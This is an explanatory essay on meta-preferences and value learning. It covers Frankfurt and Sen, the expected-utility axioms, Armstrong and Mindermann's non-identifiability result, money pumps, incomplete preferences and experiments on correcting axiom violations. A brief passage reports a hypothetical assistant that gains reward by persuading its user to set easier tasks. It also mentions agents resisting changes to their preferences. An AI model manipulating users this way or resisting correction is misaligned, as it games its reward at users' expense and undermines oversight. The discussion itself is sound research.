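# Whether preferences about preferences can be made consistent enough to optimise safely

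## What preferences about preferences are, and why a system that learns values needs them

A meta-preference is a preference about which preferences to have, or about how one's own preferences should be weighed and combined. The usual example is a smoker who wants a cigarette and also wants not to want it. The craving is an object-level preference, meaning a preference between outcomes or states of the world, such as smoking or not smoking tonight. The wish not to have the craving is a meta-preference, because it is about another preference. Philosophers and economists have studied such wishes since the 1970s. They also matter to AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people want, because part of that research relies on value learning, in which an AI system infers what people want from evidence and then acts on it. Such a system has to decide what to do when the smoker's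 two preferences conflict.

Someone who enjoys cigarettes and also values healthy lungs has two conflicting object-level preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) describes people as also having meta-preferences, which are preferences about which side should win such a conflict, and at what cost.

Charlie Steiner's talk *Meta-Preferences Are Weird* gives three readings of the smoker's wish to quit. It could mean that the smoker would take a pill that ended the smoking, that the smoker has the feelings and ways of talking that go with wanting to quit, or that the smoker, if training a superhuman AI, would try to edit its code so that smoking did not count as a real preference. One of these can be true of a person without the others. Someone can talk about quitting for twenty years and never take the pill, or take the pill without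 caring how an AI models smokers. Steiner thinks the three have no shared essence, only a shared pattern. On this view, preferences are patterns that people use to predict and describe one another, and meta-preferences are a subset of them. If so, no single hidden fact settles whether the smoker "really" wants to quit, and a system that learns only from choices may reach a different answer from one that learns only from what people say.

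### Preferences, utility functions and levels

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, such as someone preferring X to Y. In the formal theory, a preference relation collects all of a person's comparisons over a set of options. X ≽ Y means that X is at least as good as Y for that person. Strict preference, X ≻ Y, holds when X ≽ Y but not Y ≽ X. Indifference holds when both X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X.

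A preference relation is complete if it ranks every pair of options, either placing one above the other or ranking them as equal. Incomplete preferences leave some pairs unranked, which differs from ranking them as equal. A relation is transitive if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z imply X ≽ Z. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

A utility function u gives each outcome a number, so that X ≻ Y exactly when u(X) > u(Y). A preference relation can have a utility function only if it is complete and transitive. At this stage the numbers represent only the order of the outcomes, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1 represent the same ranking of three outcomes. Measuring how much more someone wants one thing than another requires further structure, which usually comes from asking about gambles.

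That is the setting of the theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Its objects are lotteries, each of which assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote the theorem out for the proof checker Lean 4, which verified it. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: the comparisons never run in a circle.
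- Continuity: if q lies between a better lottery p and a worse one r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and some other mixture is worse.
- Independence: if p is better than q, then a chance of p, with r otherwise, is better than the same chance of q, with r otherwise.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function on outcomes such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

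Suppose a smoker ranks a cigarette above nicotine gum and gum above nothing. We can set the utility of the cigarette at 1 and of nothing at 0. If the smoker is indifferent between gum for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of the cigarette and a 30% chance of nothing, the utility of gum is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. This number summarises the smoker's choices between gambles and does not measure pleasure.

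Researchers have long disputed whether people obey these axioms, and whether they should. But this smoker may satisfy all of them. The ranking is then consistent and a utility function exists, but neither includes the wish to stop craving cigarettes, because that wish is a preference about preferences.

First-level preferences are between outcomes, second-level preferences are about first-level preferences, and so on. Franklin and colleagues suggest that the desire for consistency in one's ethics belongs at the third level, since it concerns how people settle conflicts among their preferences. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an early post by the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a case in which the levels conflict. In an old joke, the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser orders apple pie rather than blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry. Many people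 have a meta-preference against choosing like that, and want the options they do not take to make no difference to their choice among the rest. Yet the same people may take the second-largest piece of cake to avoid seeming greedy, and which piece is second-largest depends on what else is on the plate. If they stand by that choice on reflection, they have a third-level preference for following their first-level preference over their second-level one.

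### Frankfurt, Jeffrey and Sen

The modern discussion goes back to Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which argued that persons differ from other creatures because they can want to have different desires. Ted Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* sets out the vocabulary. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that succeeds in producing action. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will, rather than just to feel it. Frankfurt contrasted a "wanton", who does not care which desire he acts on, with an unwilling addict, who takes the drug but regards the craving as a force other than his own. He thereby added the idea that people can disown a desire even though they have it and act on it.

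The philosopher and decision theorist Richard Jeffrey gave these comparisons a logical form in "Preference among Preferences" (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 1974). Whether this is possible depends on what people rank. Economists usually assume that people rank bundles of goods, which can't contain preferences. Most philosophers assume that people rank propositions, and "I prefer abstaining to smoking" is a proposition, so people can rank it too. If S is smoking and A is abstaining, the smoker's object-level preference is S ≻ A, and the meta-preference is (A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A). The two formulas don't contradict each other because they rank different things.

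In *Rational Fools* (1977), the economist Amartya Sen extended the idea of preferences about preferences from single preferences to whole rankings. He objected to using one ordering both to describe what a person chooses and to measure how well off the person is. He argued that people also act from commitment, doing what they think is right without benefiting from it, so their choices don't always reflect their welfare. According to *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), the economist John Harsanyi had earlier given each person two orderings, one ethical and one subjective, but no basis for choosing between them when they conflict. Sen proposed ranking the orderings themselves. Someone who says "I wish I liked vegetarian foods more" ranks an ordering that puts the vegetarian dish above the lamb higher than one that puts the lamb first. Sen also held that evidence for commitment has to include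 introspection and discussion, as well as observed choices. Forty years later, machine learning researchers encountered the same difficulty in learning from choices alone and proved that it exists.

### Why behaviour does not reveal what a person wants

The standard technique for learning values from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function (numbers for actions in situations, much like utilities) that explains what a person does, assuming that the person acts optimally apart from random slips. The smoker doesn't fit this assumption, because lighting up twenty times a day is not a random slip. *Learning (meta-)preferences* lists other cases that "true preferences plus noise" does not easily fit: people who procrastinate though they would rather get on with the job, people with prejudices they do not want, and addicts who would never have chosen addiction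 beforehand.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that a system cannot correct for a person's biases by learning them along with the reward unless it makes further assumptions. Their model has three parts: a policy π, which is what the person does in every situation; a reward function R; and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all of the person's rationality and bias. The system knows π perfectly but sees nothing else, and it has to find a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. For every policy and every reward function, there is a planner that connects them, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce π regardless. Behaviour alone therefore puts no constraint on the reward.

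Three of their constructions, applied to a smoker who accepts every cigarette on offer, look like this:

| Explanation | Reward for smoking | Reward for abstaining | How the person chooses | Prediction | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contented smoker | 1 | 0 | takes the higher reward | smokes | cigarettes |
| Compulsive smoker | −1 | 0 | takes the lower reward | smokes | a way to quit |
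| Pure habit | 0 | 0 | smokes regardless of reward | smokes | nothing in particular |

No observation of the smoking can distinguish these rows. Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists normally do, does not work either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and reward together. All three rows are close to the minimum, because each takes little more to write down than the behaviour itself. Every pair (p, R) also has a counterpart, (−p, −R), which reverses the sign of both the reward and the planner's response to it and is about equally simple. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a person's reward function from its exact opposite. Whatever a system does without knowing which reward function is right, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

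These results assume a programming language in which a few basic operations are short to write, which seems a mild condition. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation humans would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a true account of human bias would need a lot of detail, and that people disagree widely about what is rational, across cultures and even with themselves.

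An appendix to the paper covers whether observing a person's internal reasoning would reveal their preferences. In its example, a poker player, Alice, calls a bet from Bob. She may want the money and judge from her cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and judge from his confident manner that she probably will. These two possible reward functions are exact negatives of each other, but both lead her to call. The steps of her reasoning would tell them apart, but only for an observer who already knew which of her internal states stood for the cards and which for Bob's manner.

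Observing more behaviour does not help by itself. Taking Steiner's pill is one more act, so it belongs to π and also has rival explanations. The smoker may want to be free of the craving, or may have given in to a nagging spouse. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. No amount of observation can supply these. People routinely apply such assumptions to each other, and often agree.

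Meta-preferences are a natural place to look for them. *Learning (meta-)preferences* proposes that something counts as a bias only if the person endorses it as a bias at some level. By that rule, a smoker who disowns the craving belongs in the second row of the table, and one who is happy with it belongs in the first. The rule is itself a normative assumption, but it lets the person, rather than the programmer, decide what counts as a bias.

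This cannot be a complete account, because people are blind to many of their own biases and cannot disown a prejudice they haven't noticed. Another question is how much weight disowning a preference should carry. The post always let higher-level preferences overrule lower-level ones, admittedly because it was unclear how to weigh them. Franklin and colleagues, including Armstrong, take the more plausible view that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong object-level one. Armstrong's later proposal, which he calls synthesis, uses weights.

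Some philosophers and economists would avoid the need for meta-preferences by appealing to idealised preferences, the ones a person would have with full information, a calm mood and time to think. Franklin and colleagues answer that choosing these conditions already expresses a meta-preference. Someone may feel that their true preferences emerge in the middle of events rather than in calm reflection, and a system that insists on calm has overruled that person before it infers anything. This seems right, and it means that a value learner designed to work without meta-preferences probably uses its designer's.

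### Three separate questions

Whether a system could rely on meta-preferences for this purpose depends on three things that are easy to confuse. One is whether anyone can define meta-preferences without paradox. There is no obvious highest level of preference, and a preference can refer to itself, as when someone wants a system to ignore all their meta-preferences, including this one.

Another question is whether a person, or a system acting for the person, can make preferences about preferences consistent. A smoker might prefer being an abstainer to being a moderate smoker, being a moderate smoker to being a carefree one, and being a carefree smoker to being an abstainer. No utility function can represent that cycle. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite survey research in which the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values, so a system that asks the same questions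 in a different order may get different answers.

The last question is whether the result is safe to optimise, and success with the other two does not settle it. If a set of preferences satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so does the same set with every preference reversed. A system could hold a consistent account of the smoker's preferences and still put all its effort into supplying cigarettes, even though the smoker wanted to quit.

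## Which consistency conditions could apply, and what supports them

Imposing the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on a person's preferences requires a justification. Other consistency conditions could apply within a single level, such as to preferences about smoking alone or to preferences about craving alone. Conditions could also apply across levels and govern how a preference about preferences bears on the ones below it.

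### Conditions within a level

Decision theorists discuss four main conditions on preferences at a single level. Each has a hard case in which a sensible person seems to violate it.

- Completeness: the person ranks any two options or counts them as equal. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The person prefers neither, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't tip the choice. If the two were exactly equal the dollar would have tipped it, so the person has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.
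- Transitivity: preferences carry over from pair to pair and never run in a circle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in each case prefers less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of something else does not change their ranking. Someone might prefer $1 million for certain to an even chance of $3 million, yet prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with every chance reduced to two-thirds of what it was, so independence requires the same answer in both.
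- Indifference to options not chosen: the choice between two options stays the same when a third, which the person does not take, joins or leaves the menu. Politely taking the second-largest slice of cake breaks this condition.

All four conditions can also fail for preferences about preferences. For example, someone may have no ranking between being a more ambitious person and being a more contented one, and adding a little ambition to the first option may not give them one.

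Imposing the conditions without support can lead a system to misinterpret people's decisions. According to *Learning (meta-)preferences*, a system that looks for a reward function has already assumed transitivity and independence, which human decisions typically lack. To make the decisions fit, it has to invent influences that the person would disown, such as an effect of the position of Venus on the desire for a cigarette. Armstrong calls a property that people want their decisions to have, but that the decisions lack, a "decision desideratum". On that view, a consistency condition is the content of a meta-preference and applies to people who want it. The rival view is that some conditions apply to everyone, and its main support is the money pump.

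### The money-pump argument for transitivity

In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, an academic holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C because an extra $500 does not make up for the lost prestige, but prefers C to A because an extra $1,000 does. The dean offers the academic three trades.

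| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Pays | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | $20 | $20 |
| 2 | C | B | $20 | $40 |
| 3 | B | A | $20 | $60 |

The academic now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again. To get from this story to the conclusion that cyclic preferences are irrational, one needs several premises:

- Anyone who prefers one option to another would pay some small sum to get it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, this has to hold however much the person has already paid.
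- The trades are possible, though they need not be likely.
- The person's preferences stay the same throughout.
- The person knows all the offers in advance and can predict their own later choices.
- Only the options still available should guide a choice. Gustafsson calls this decision-tree separability.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- If some preferences would force a person into irrationality in one possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

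As it stands, the dean's scheme fails if the academic looks ahead. The academic can see that the third trade would be tempting, so accepting the second would mean ending up with A and being $60 poorer. The academic prefers C to that and so refuses the second trade, having paid $20 for a contract that was worth the price.

Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers to go away for $20. If the academic refuses, the dean will offer to swap A for B, and after another refusal, A for C. Accepting any offer ends the matter. At the last offer the academic would take C, so the middle offer is really a choice between B and C, and the academic would take B. The opening offer is then a choice between A less $20 and B, and the academic prefers A less $20. Because the academic foresees the later choices, they pay $20 to keep a contract that three refusals would have kept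 for free.

Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, shows how someone with cyclic preferences could avoid losing money to a money pump. One option "covers" another if the person prefers it to the other and to everything the other is preferred to. Contract A covers A less $20. Someone who never ends a series of choices with a covered option will never pay for nothing. But they must sometimes take the less preferred of two options because of a third that is no longer available, which violates decision-tree separability. Gustafsson thinks this lets a sunk cost guide a choice, while Thoma sees nothing wrong with judging a series of choices as a whole. The money pump shows at least that someone with cyclic preferences must either lose money or sometimes act against a preference. Whether that makes them irrational depends on whether rationality requires separability.

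### When the options are preferences

The smoker with cyclic meta-preferences ranked abstainer above moderate smoker, moderate above carefree, and carefree above abstainer. The fact that nobody sells these conditions does not by itself defeat the money-pump argument against the cycle, because the argument needs only a possible trade, and a pill that changed someone's cravings seems possible.

A better objection is that a trade may change the person's preferences. Someone who pays to go from abstainer to carefree smoker may then have a carefree smoker's outlook, with no wish to become moderate, and so refuse the second trade. In that case the three-trade pump fails, because it assumes constant preferences. The objection doesn't affect Gustafsson's revised version, in which accepting any offer ends the series. The person makes every decision while still an abstainer, so the argument that it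 is worth paying $20 at the start still holds.

Even that version doesn't apply to some meta-preferences. Gustafsson discusses preferences that no possible choice could express, such as preferring mountaineering to staying at home when the only alternative to home is Rome. No one can offer that choice, because once mountaineering is available, Rome is no longer the only alternative. He redescribes the option in terms of what the person reasonably cares about, in this case avoiding cowardice, and builds the pump from that. Now take a smoker who wants to become an abstainer by effort and not by taking a pill. No seller can supply this, because a bought preference is not the one the smoker wanted. Redescription doesn't help, because what the smoker cares about is where the preference came from. Many meta-preferences are probably like this, including the wish to hold values that no one has manipulated.

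For preferences about preferences, the better argument against cycles is that preferences should be able to guide a choice. If a system has to help the smoker become one of three kinds of person, and the smoker's preferences among them form a cycle, the system can't use those preferences to choose, because the smoker prefers another option to each one. This argument doesn't depend on trades, but it doesn't fully support transitivity either, since preferences can guide a choice under much weaker conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes. For example, if the smoker preferred a fourth way of living to all three, the system could choose that one despite the cycle among the others.

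### The dispute over completeness

Gustafsson also has a money pump for completeness. Suppose someone owns the egg and has a gap between it and the album that a dollar or two does not close. The owner hears four offers in turn, and accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

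The owner has no preference at the last offer and might accept or refuse it. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave the owner with the album less $1 instead of the album, and can't lead to anything the owner prefers to the album, so a cautious owner accepts it. That makes the second offer a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, and again the owner might choose either. Refusing the first offer could then leave the owner with the egg less $2, and can't lead to anything the owner prefers to the egg less $1. A cautious owner therefore accepts the first offer and pays $1 for the egg, which the owner could have kept for free by refusing all four offers.

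Under Thornley's policy, an agent avoids the loss by never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. An owner with this policy who refuses the album will not later accept the album less $1, and one who refuses to pay $1 will not later pay $2, so refusing the first offer is safe. Thornley proves that the policy never requires agents to act against a preference, as long as their strict preferences are transitive, they know the offers in advance, and they can predict their later choices. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turns the idea into a formal rule, under which an agent may choose any currently acceptable plan that no other currently acceptable plan beat earlier. He proves that agents using this rule avoid sure losses even under uncertainty. Instead of transitivity, he assumes the weaker condition that no cycle of preferences contains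 a strict preference.

The policy violates decision-tree separability because it takes into account offers that are no longer available. Gustafsson counts this against the policy because he is asking what rationality requires. Thornley is asking what advanced AI systems will do, and sees no reason why they would avoid a policy that has no disadvantage for them. Thornley seems right. If so, this weakens the case for full transitivity, independence and continuity as well as completeness, because Gustafsson's arguments for those three conditions all assume completeness. His argument against cycles of strict preference doesn't, so the condition that rules out such cycles has the strongest support of the group.

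The answers about the egg and the album do not by themselves prove that gaps exist. Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring* that the inference relies on transitivity. Someone who assumes completeness could read the same answers as showing that the person is indifferent between the egg and the album, and that indifference is not transitive. Whether we say the person has broken completeness or transitivity therefore depends on which condition we were already inclined to keep.

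John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why not subagents*, argue that systems with gaps in their preferences will tend to fill them. They compare such a system to two people who share a pizza and can each veto a change. If one of them vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy, they may miss a later swap from anchovy to pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. They would do better to commit in advance to making certain trades with some probability, which would complete their joint preferences. In the comments, Thornley replied that if they can see the pepperoni coming, they can just accept the anchovy. Wentworth answered that real agents seldom know which trades are coming, and that small decision trees are a poor model of the world. Thornley then treated the uncertain offer as a gamble. If there is a 50% chance of the pepperoni offer and they would accept it with probability p,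 then accepting anchovy gives them a 0.5p chance of pepperoni and anchovy otherwise. They can compare that gamble with mushroom, and if they have no preference between the two, neither choice is a sure loss.

More importantly, Thornley conceded in the same exchange that an agent lacks the usual reason to keep a gap in its preferences. Agents usually resist changes to their preferences because the changed agent would act in ways they now dislike, but an agent with a gap has nothing against either way of filling it. His policy may also fill gaps gradually as the agent's past choices accumulate, although he thinks this might take a very long time or never finish. Petersen is more optimistic. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but it chose arbitrarily and its preferences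 have not changed.

A system acting for a person could fill gaps in the person's preferences in the same way, and whether that does harm depends on the gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that more thought would close in exactly one way, gaps that it could close in several ways, and gaps that nothing will close, as when someone cannot rank the destruction of the pyramids at Giza against the extinction of the giant panda. Asking a person to think longer is harmless if only one answer is possible. If several are possible, the way the system asks may affect which one the person reaches, such as whether they become ambitious or contented.

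### Expected utility as a standard of rationality

Some alignment researchers reject the whole standard of maximising expected utility. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for rationality. They argue that it isn't necessary because a rational agent needs only preferences that it could extend into a complete and consistent set. They also cite a result that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can compute fully consistent choices in a reasonable time. Meeting the standard also reveals little about an agent, since one can describe even an agent that does nothing as maximising some utility function.

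Completeness can also create bad incentives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine an assistant that earns reward for doing whatever task its user sets and adds up its rewards across tasks. It gains by persuading the user to set easier tasks. They suggest giving it complete preferences within each series of tasks but gaps between series, so that it has no reason to steer the user. They admit that nobody knows how to build this at scale, and Thornley's concession about gaps also applies.

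The objection that expected utility theory isn't sufficient matters most for meta-preferences, because the theory covers how to get what one prefers but not which preferences are worth having. A defender could fairly reply that it was only ever a theory of choosing means, but that leaves a value learner without guidance when the smoker's two preferences conflict.

In *Rational choice*, Arif Ahmed counts someone's choices as irrational only if they could be talked out of them by an argument from their own choices. Formally, the choices are rational if, in every possible series of decisions, choosing step by step could lead only to outcomes the person would accept if they could choose directly from everything available at the start. For example, a drinker might want exactly one glass of wine but always prefer two to one when offered another. If a host offers the glasses one at a time, the drinker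 ends up with none or two. The drinker can see the problem and would be glad if the host agreed to stop at one.

This test permits some cycles. Suppose the smoker with the cycle above would accept either abstaining or moderate smoking when choosing from all three options at once. However anyone divides the decision into stages, some route leads to one of those two, so nobody can show the smoker that the cycle frustrates their aims. A smoker with the same cycle who would accept only abstaining fails the test. If this smoker is offered moderate smoking now or a later choice between abstaining and carefree smoking, neither route ends in abstaining. In an appendix, Ahmed extends the test to uncertainty and shows that it also rules out a violation of a condition close to independence.

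The test also helps when each step makes almost no difference but the steps add up to serious harm, as with smoking one more cigarette. Ahmed discusses Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who once a week for 100 weeks can accept an imperceptible increase in permanent pain for $10,000. Each step looks worthwhile, but accepting them all leaves the self-torturer with $1 million and in constant agony. On Ahmed's account these preferences are rational, and the mistake is to compare only neighbouring steps instead of asking which final outcomes are acceptable and stopping at one of them.

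Ahmed allows only arguments based on a person's own choices. This restriction matters because a very persuasive AI system could perhaps talk people out of almost anything. But it also means that the test cannot be used to criticise bad ends. A smoker who wholeheartedly wants to smoke passes, and so does someone who is indifferent to any pain they will feel on a future Tuesday.

### The pie and the cake

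The condition about unchosen options shows how much these tests depend on the way we describe the options. Morgenbesser's switch from apple to blueberry pie on hearing about the cherry looks absurd, and taking the second-largest slice of cake looks polite. Yet the two patterns are the same:

| Options | Pie chosen | Options | Slice chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| apple, blueberry | apple | small, medium | small |
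| apple, blueberry, cherry | blueberry | small, medium, large | medium |

No rule about menus and choices alone can forbid one pattern and allow the other. Both patterns fail Ahmed's test when it is applied to these labels. If Morgenbesser has to choose between cherry now and a later choice of the other two, he gets cherry or apple, and never the blueberry he wanted from all three. If a host offers the guest the large slice and gives it away when the guest declines, the guest takes the small slice and never gets the medium one. However, the guest does not mind, because the guest wanted a slice that did not look greedy.

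We can treat taking the medium slice while a larger one is on the plate as a different option from taking it when it is the largest left. The guest then breaks no condition. But Morgenbesser can likewise say that blueberry when cherry is available is a different dessert from blueberry when it isn't. If every such difference counts, the condition rules out nothing. Gustafsson's solution is to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference, so we must first judge what it is rational to care about.

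In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, the person makes that judgement, through a third-level preference that makes an exception for good manners. Armstrong wanted a system that could work this out for itself by proposing the condition, finding the cake counterexample, and correctly predicting that people would accept the exception. The example suggests that a value learner needs some of a person's meta-preferences before it can make their object-level preferences consistent, because it needs them to identify what counts as an inconsistency.

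### Conditions across levels

Money-pump arguments give little support to conditions that link preferences at one level to preferences at the next. A smoker can crave cigarettes and wish not to crave them without having cyclic preferences at either level, so an exploiter has no cycle to use. Someone who pays a friend to hide the cigarettes and later pays to get them back does lose money, but because their preferences are inconsistent over time. The case for these conditions has to rest on what a system needs to work well, or on what people want for themselves. There are five candidate conditions.

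Agreement requires a person's preferences to match the ones they want to have. In Jeffrey's notation, where A is abstaining and S is smoking, someone with the meta-preference (A ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ A) should also have the preference A ≻ S. An unwilling smoker violates this condition by wanting to prefer abstaining but still preferring to smoke. Either losing the craving or coming to approve of it would restore agreement, so a system that aimed only at agreement might make the smoker content with the craving if that were easier than removing it.

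An ordering condition would let each meta-preference refer only to levels below its own. This excludes the paradoxical wish to have all of one's meta-preferences ignored, but permits the third-level exception for cake. It also excludes the ordinary wish that all one's preferences fit together, because that wish refers to every level, including its own. That wish would have to be replaced by a series of narrower ones, each about the levels beneath it, and none of them is quite what the person wanted. Armstrong's post also stops the series at the fourth level, because he was unsure that the results would converge if it continued.

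Continuity here means that a small change in a meta-preference changes the result only slightly. (The von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of the same name is about probabilities.) Suppose the smoker's craving has strength 10 and the wish to be rid of it has strength w. If higher-level preferences always override lower ones, as that early post assumed, the system supplies cigarettes at w = 0 and withholds them at w = 0.01. The post also assumes that people know their own meta-preferences only roughly, so an error of that size could easily change the outcome. If the system instead scores smoking at 10 − w, small errors change the score only slightly. The decision still flips when w passes 10, so continuity is a reasonable requirement for scores but not for choices between two acts. Some people also don't want continuity. A recovering alcoholic may want the rule against drinking to be absolute because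 a rule that allowed small exceptions has failed before.

Self-endorsement requires the final set of preferences to satisfy the meta-preferences it contains. It doesn't specify how to reach such a set, and meeting it is only weak evidence of good values. A fanatic who prizes loyalty and despises doubt would meet it, but someone who suspects that a few of her values are mistaken, and wants to find out which, would not.

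The last candidate condition limits how much any one meta-preference can override. Armstrong's example is a person who wants to stop procrastinating, but not at the cost of too much imagination. Without a limit, a mild preference for simple ethical theories could override most of what someone cares about. For similar reasons, Armstrong recommends that the system be cautious and stay close to the meta-preferences people feel most strongly. The limit is hard to set for someone who discovers a deep racial prejudice in themselves and wants all of it gone, because a limit low enough to contain the preference for simplicity might leave part of the prejudice in place.

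These conditions also conflict with one another. If higher-level preferences always override lower ones, the ordering condition holds, but continuity fails and the influence of higher levels has no limit. If a limit stops the smoker's wish from fully overriding the craving, the smoker still prefers cigarettes while wishing otherwise, so agreement fails. A designer could satisfy both the limit and agreement only by changing the wish, which the smoker did not ask for.

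## Whether people want their preferences to be consistent

In Armstrong's view, a consistency condition applies to people who want it. A system can remove a cycle from someone's preferences if that person wants them to be transitive, but otherwise the transitivity comes from the system's designer. Since the 1960s, economists and psychologists have looked for evidence of whether people want consistent preferences, nearly always by offering them gambles for money.

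### Arguing with people who break an axiom

Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, broke one of his own axioms in 1952 when the economist Maurice Allais put some hypothetical choices to him. A common version of Allais's problem has two parts:

1. Choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
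2. Choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million.

Many people take the certain million in the first part and the chance of $5 million in the second. The two options share an 89% chance of $1 million in the first part and an 89% chance of nothing in the second. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, which follows from independence, people should ignore whatever the options share, and the two parts then become the same choice. Savage changed his answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought the original answer was reasonable.

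In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested which reaction was more typical. They gave 29 people problems of this kind. They then showed a defence of the principle to those who had broken it, showed Allais's case against it to those who had followed it, and let them all choose again. Breaking the principle was still the most common pattern afterwards. The sample was tiny and the money was imaginary, but Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, cite two recent, much larger experiments that replicated the result.

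### Asking about the rule first

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people about the axioms before they had broken any. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, considered six rules for choosing between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Three were transitivity, independence and indifference to options not chosen. The others were dominance (taking the lottery with the better chances of a high prize), branch independence (in effect, the sure-thing principle) and consistency (making the same choice when the same options come up again).

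The experiment had three stages. First, subjects saw each rule as a diagram, with coloured circles standing for unknown lotteries, and decided whether to let the rule make a later choice for them. Someone who selected transitivity, and then chose A over B and B over C, would automatically get A over C. Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule, such as one that would pick C over A in that case, to catch people who would agree to anything. Next, subjects made 33 lottery choices, many of them based on problems known to provoke violations. Finally, they saw every clash between their choices and a rule they had selected. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or change nothing.

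| Rule | Selected it | Of those, broke it | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Left both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options not chosen | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Dominance | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |

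The last three columns are percentages of violations, not of people, and a few violations fit none of them. The rules had different numbers of test questions, so the table can't show which rule people find hardest to follow.

Only about one subject in ten selected any given opposite rule, so most were not agreeing blindly. But selecting a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, and those who had not broke it 24% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all 468 violations of selected rules, subjects changed their choices in 47%, dropped the rule in 13% and left both unchanged in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations are often mistakes by people's own standards, since people kept the rule in 79% of the violations they resolved, but that figure excludes the third or more that they didn't resolve.

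Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, found more correction of inconsistent choices, without stating any general rule to participants. They asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, with outcomes stated as yearly spending money from age 65. When a student chose differently in two problems where an axiom required the same choice, the student saw both together, said whether it made sense to choose the same way in each, and could change either, both or neither. Students whose choices formed a cycle could rank the options or decline to.

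Of these students, 237 came back two to four weeks later for a second round. By the end of that round, their cycles had fallen from 38.1% of those possible to 5.3%, and their other inconsistencies from 22.4% to 8.4%. About half the time, the students were looking at choices that already matched, and they changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the choices that didn't match. Reconsideration produced no gain on one condition, which concerned whether people should judge an outcome by comparing it with what might have happened instead.

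### Two challenges from 2026

Economists have often cited Nielsen and Rehbeck's result as showing that violations of the rules in general are mistakes. Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data and found this too broad. The original test treated each violation as independent evidence, although one person could supply many. When they corrected for this and tested each rule separately, people changed their choices to fit the real rule more often than its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and indifference to options not chosen.

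They found no reliable difference for the other four rules. They suggest that people who break independence may really reject it, but also that people may fail to recognise violations of the more complicated rules. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. For some rules, a difference would have been very hard to detect, because subjects violated the opposite of consistency only seven times and the opposite of branch independence only eight times.

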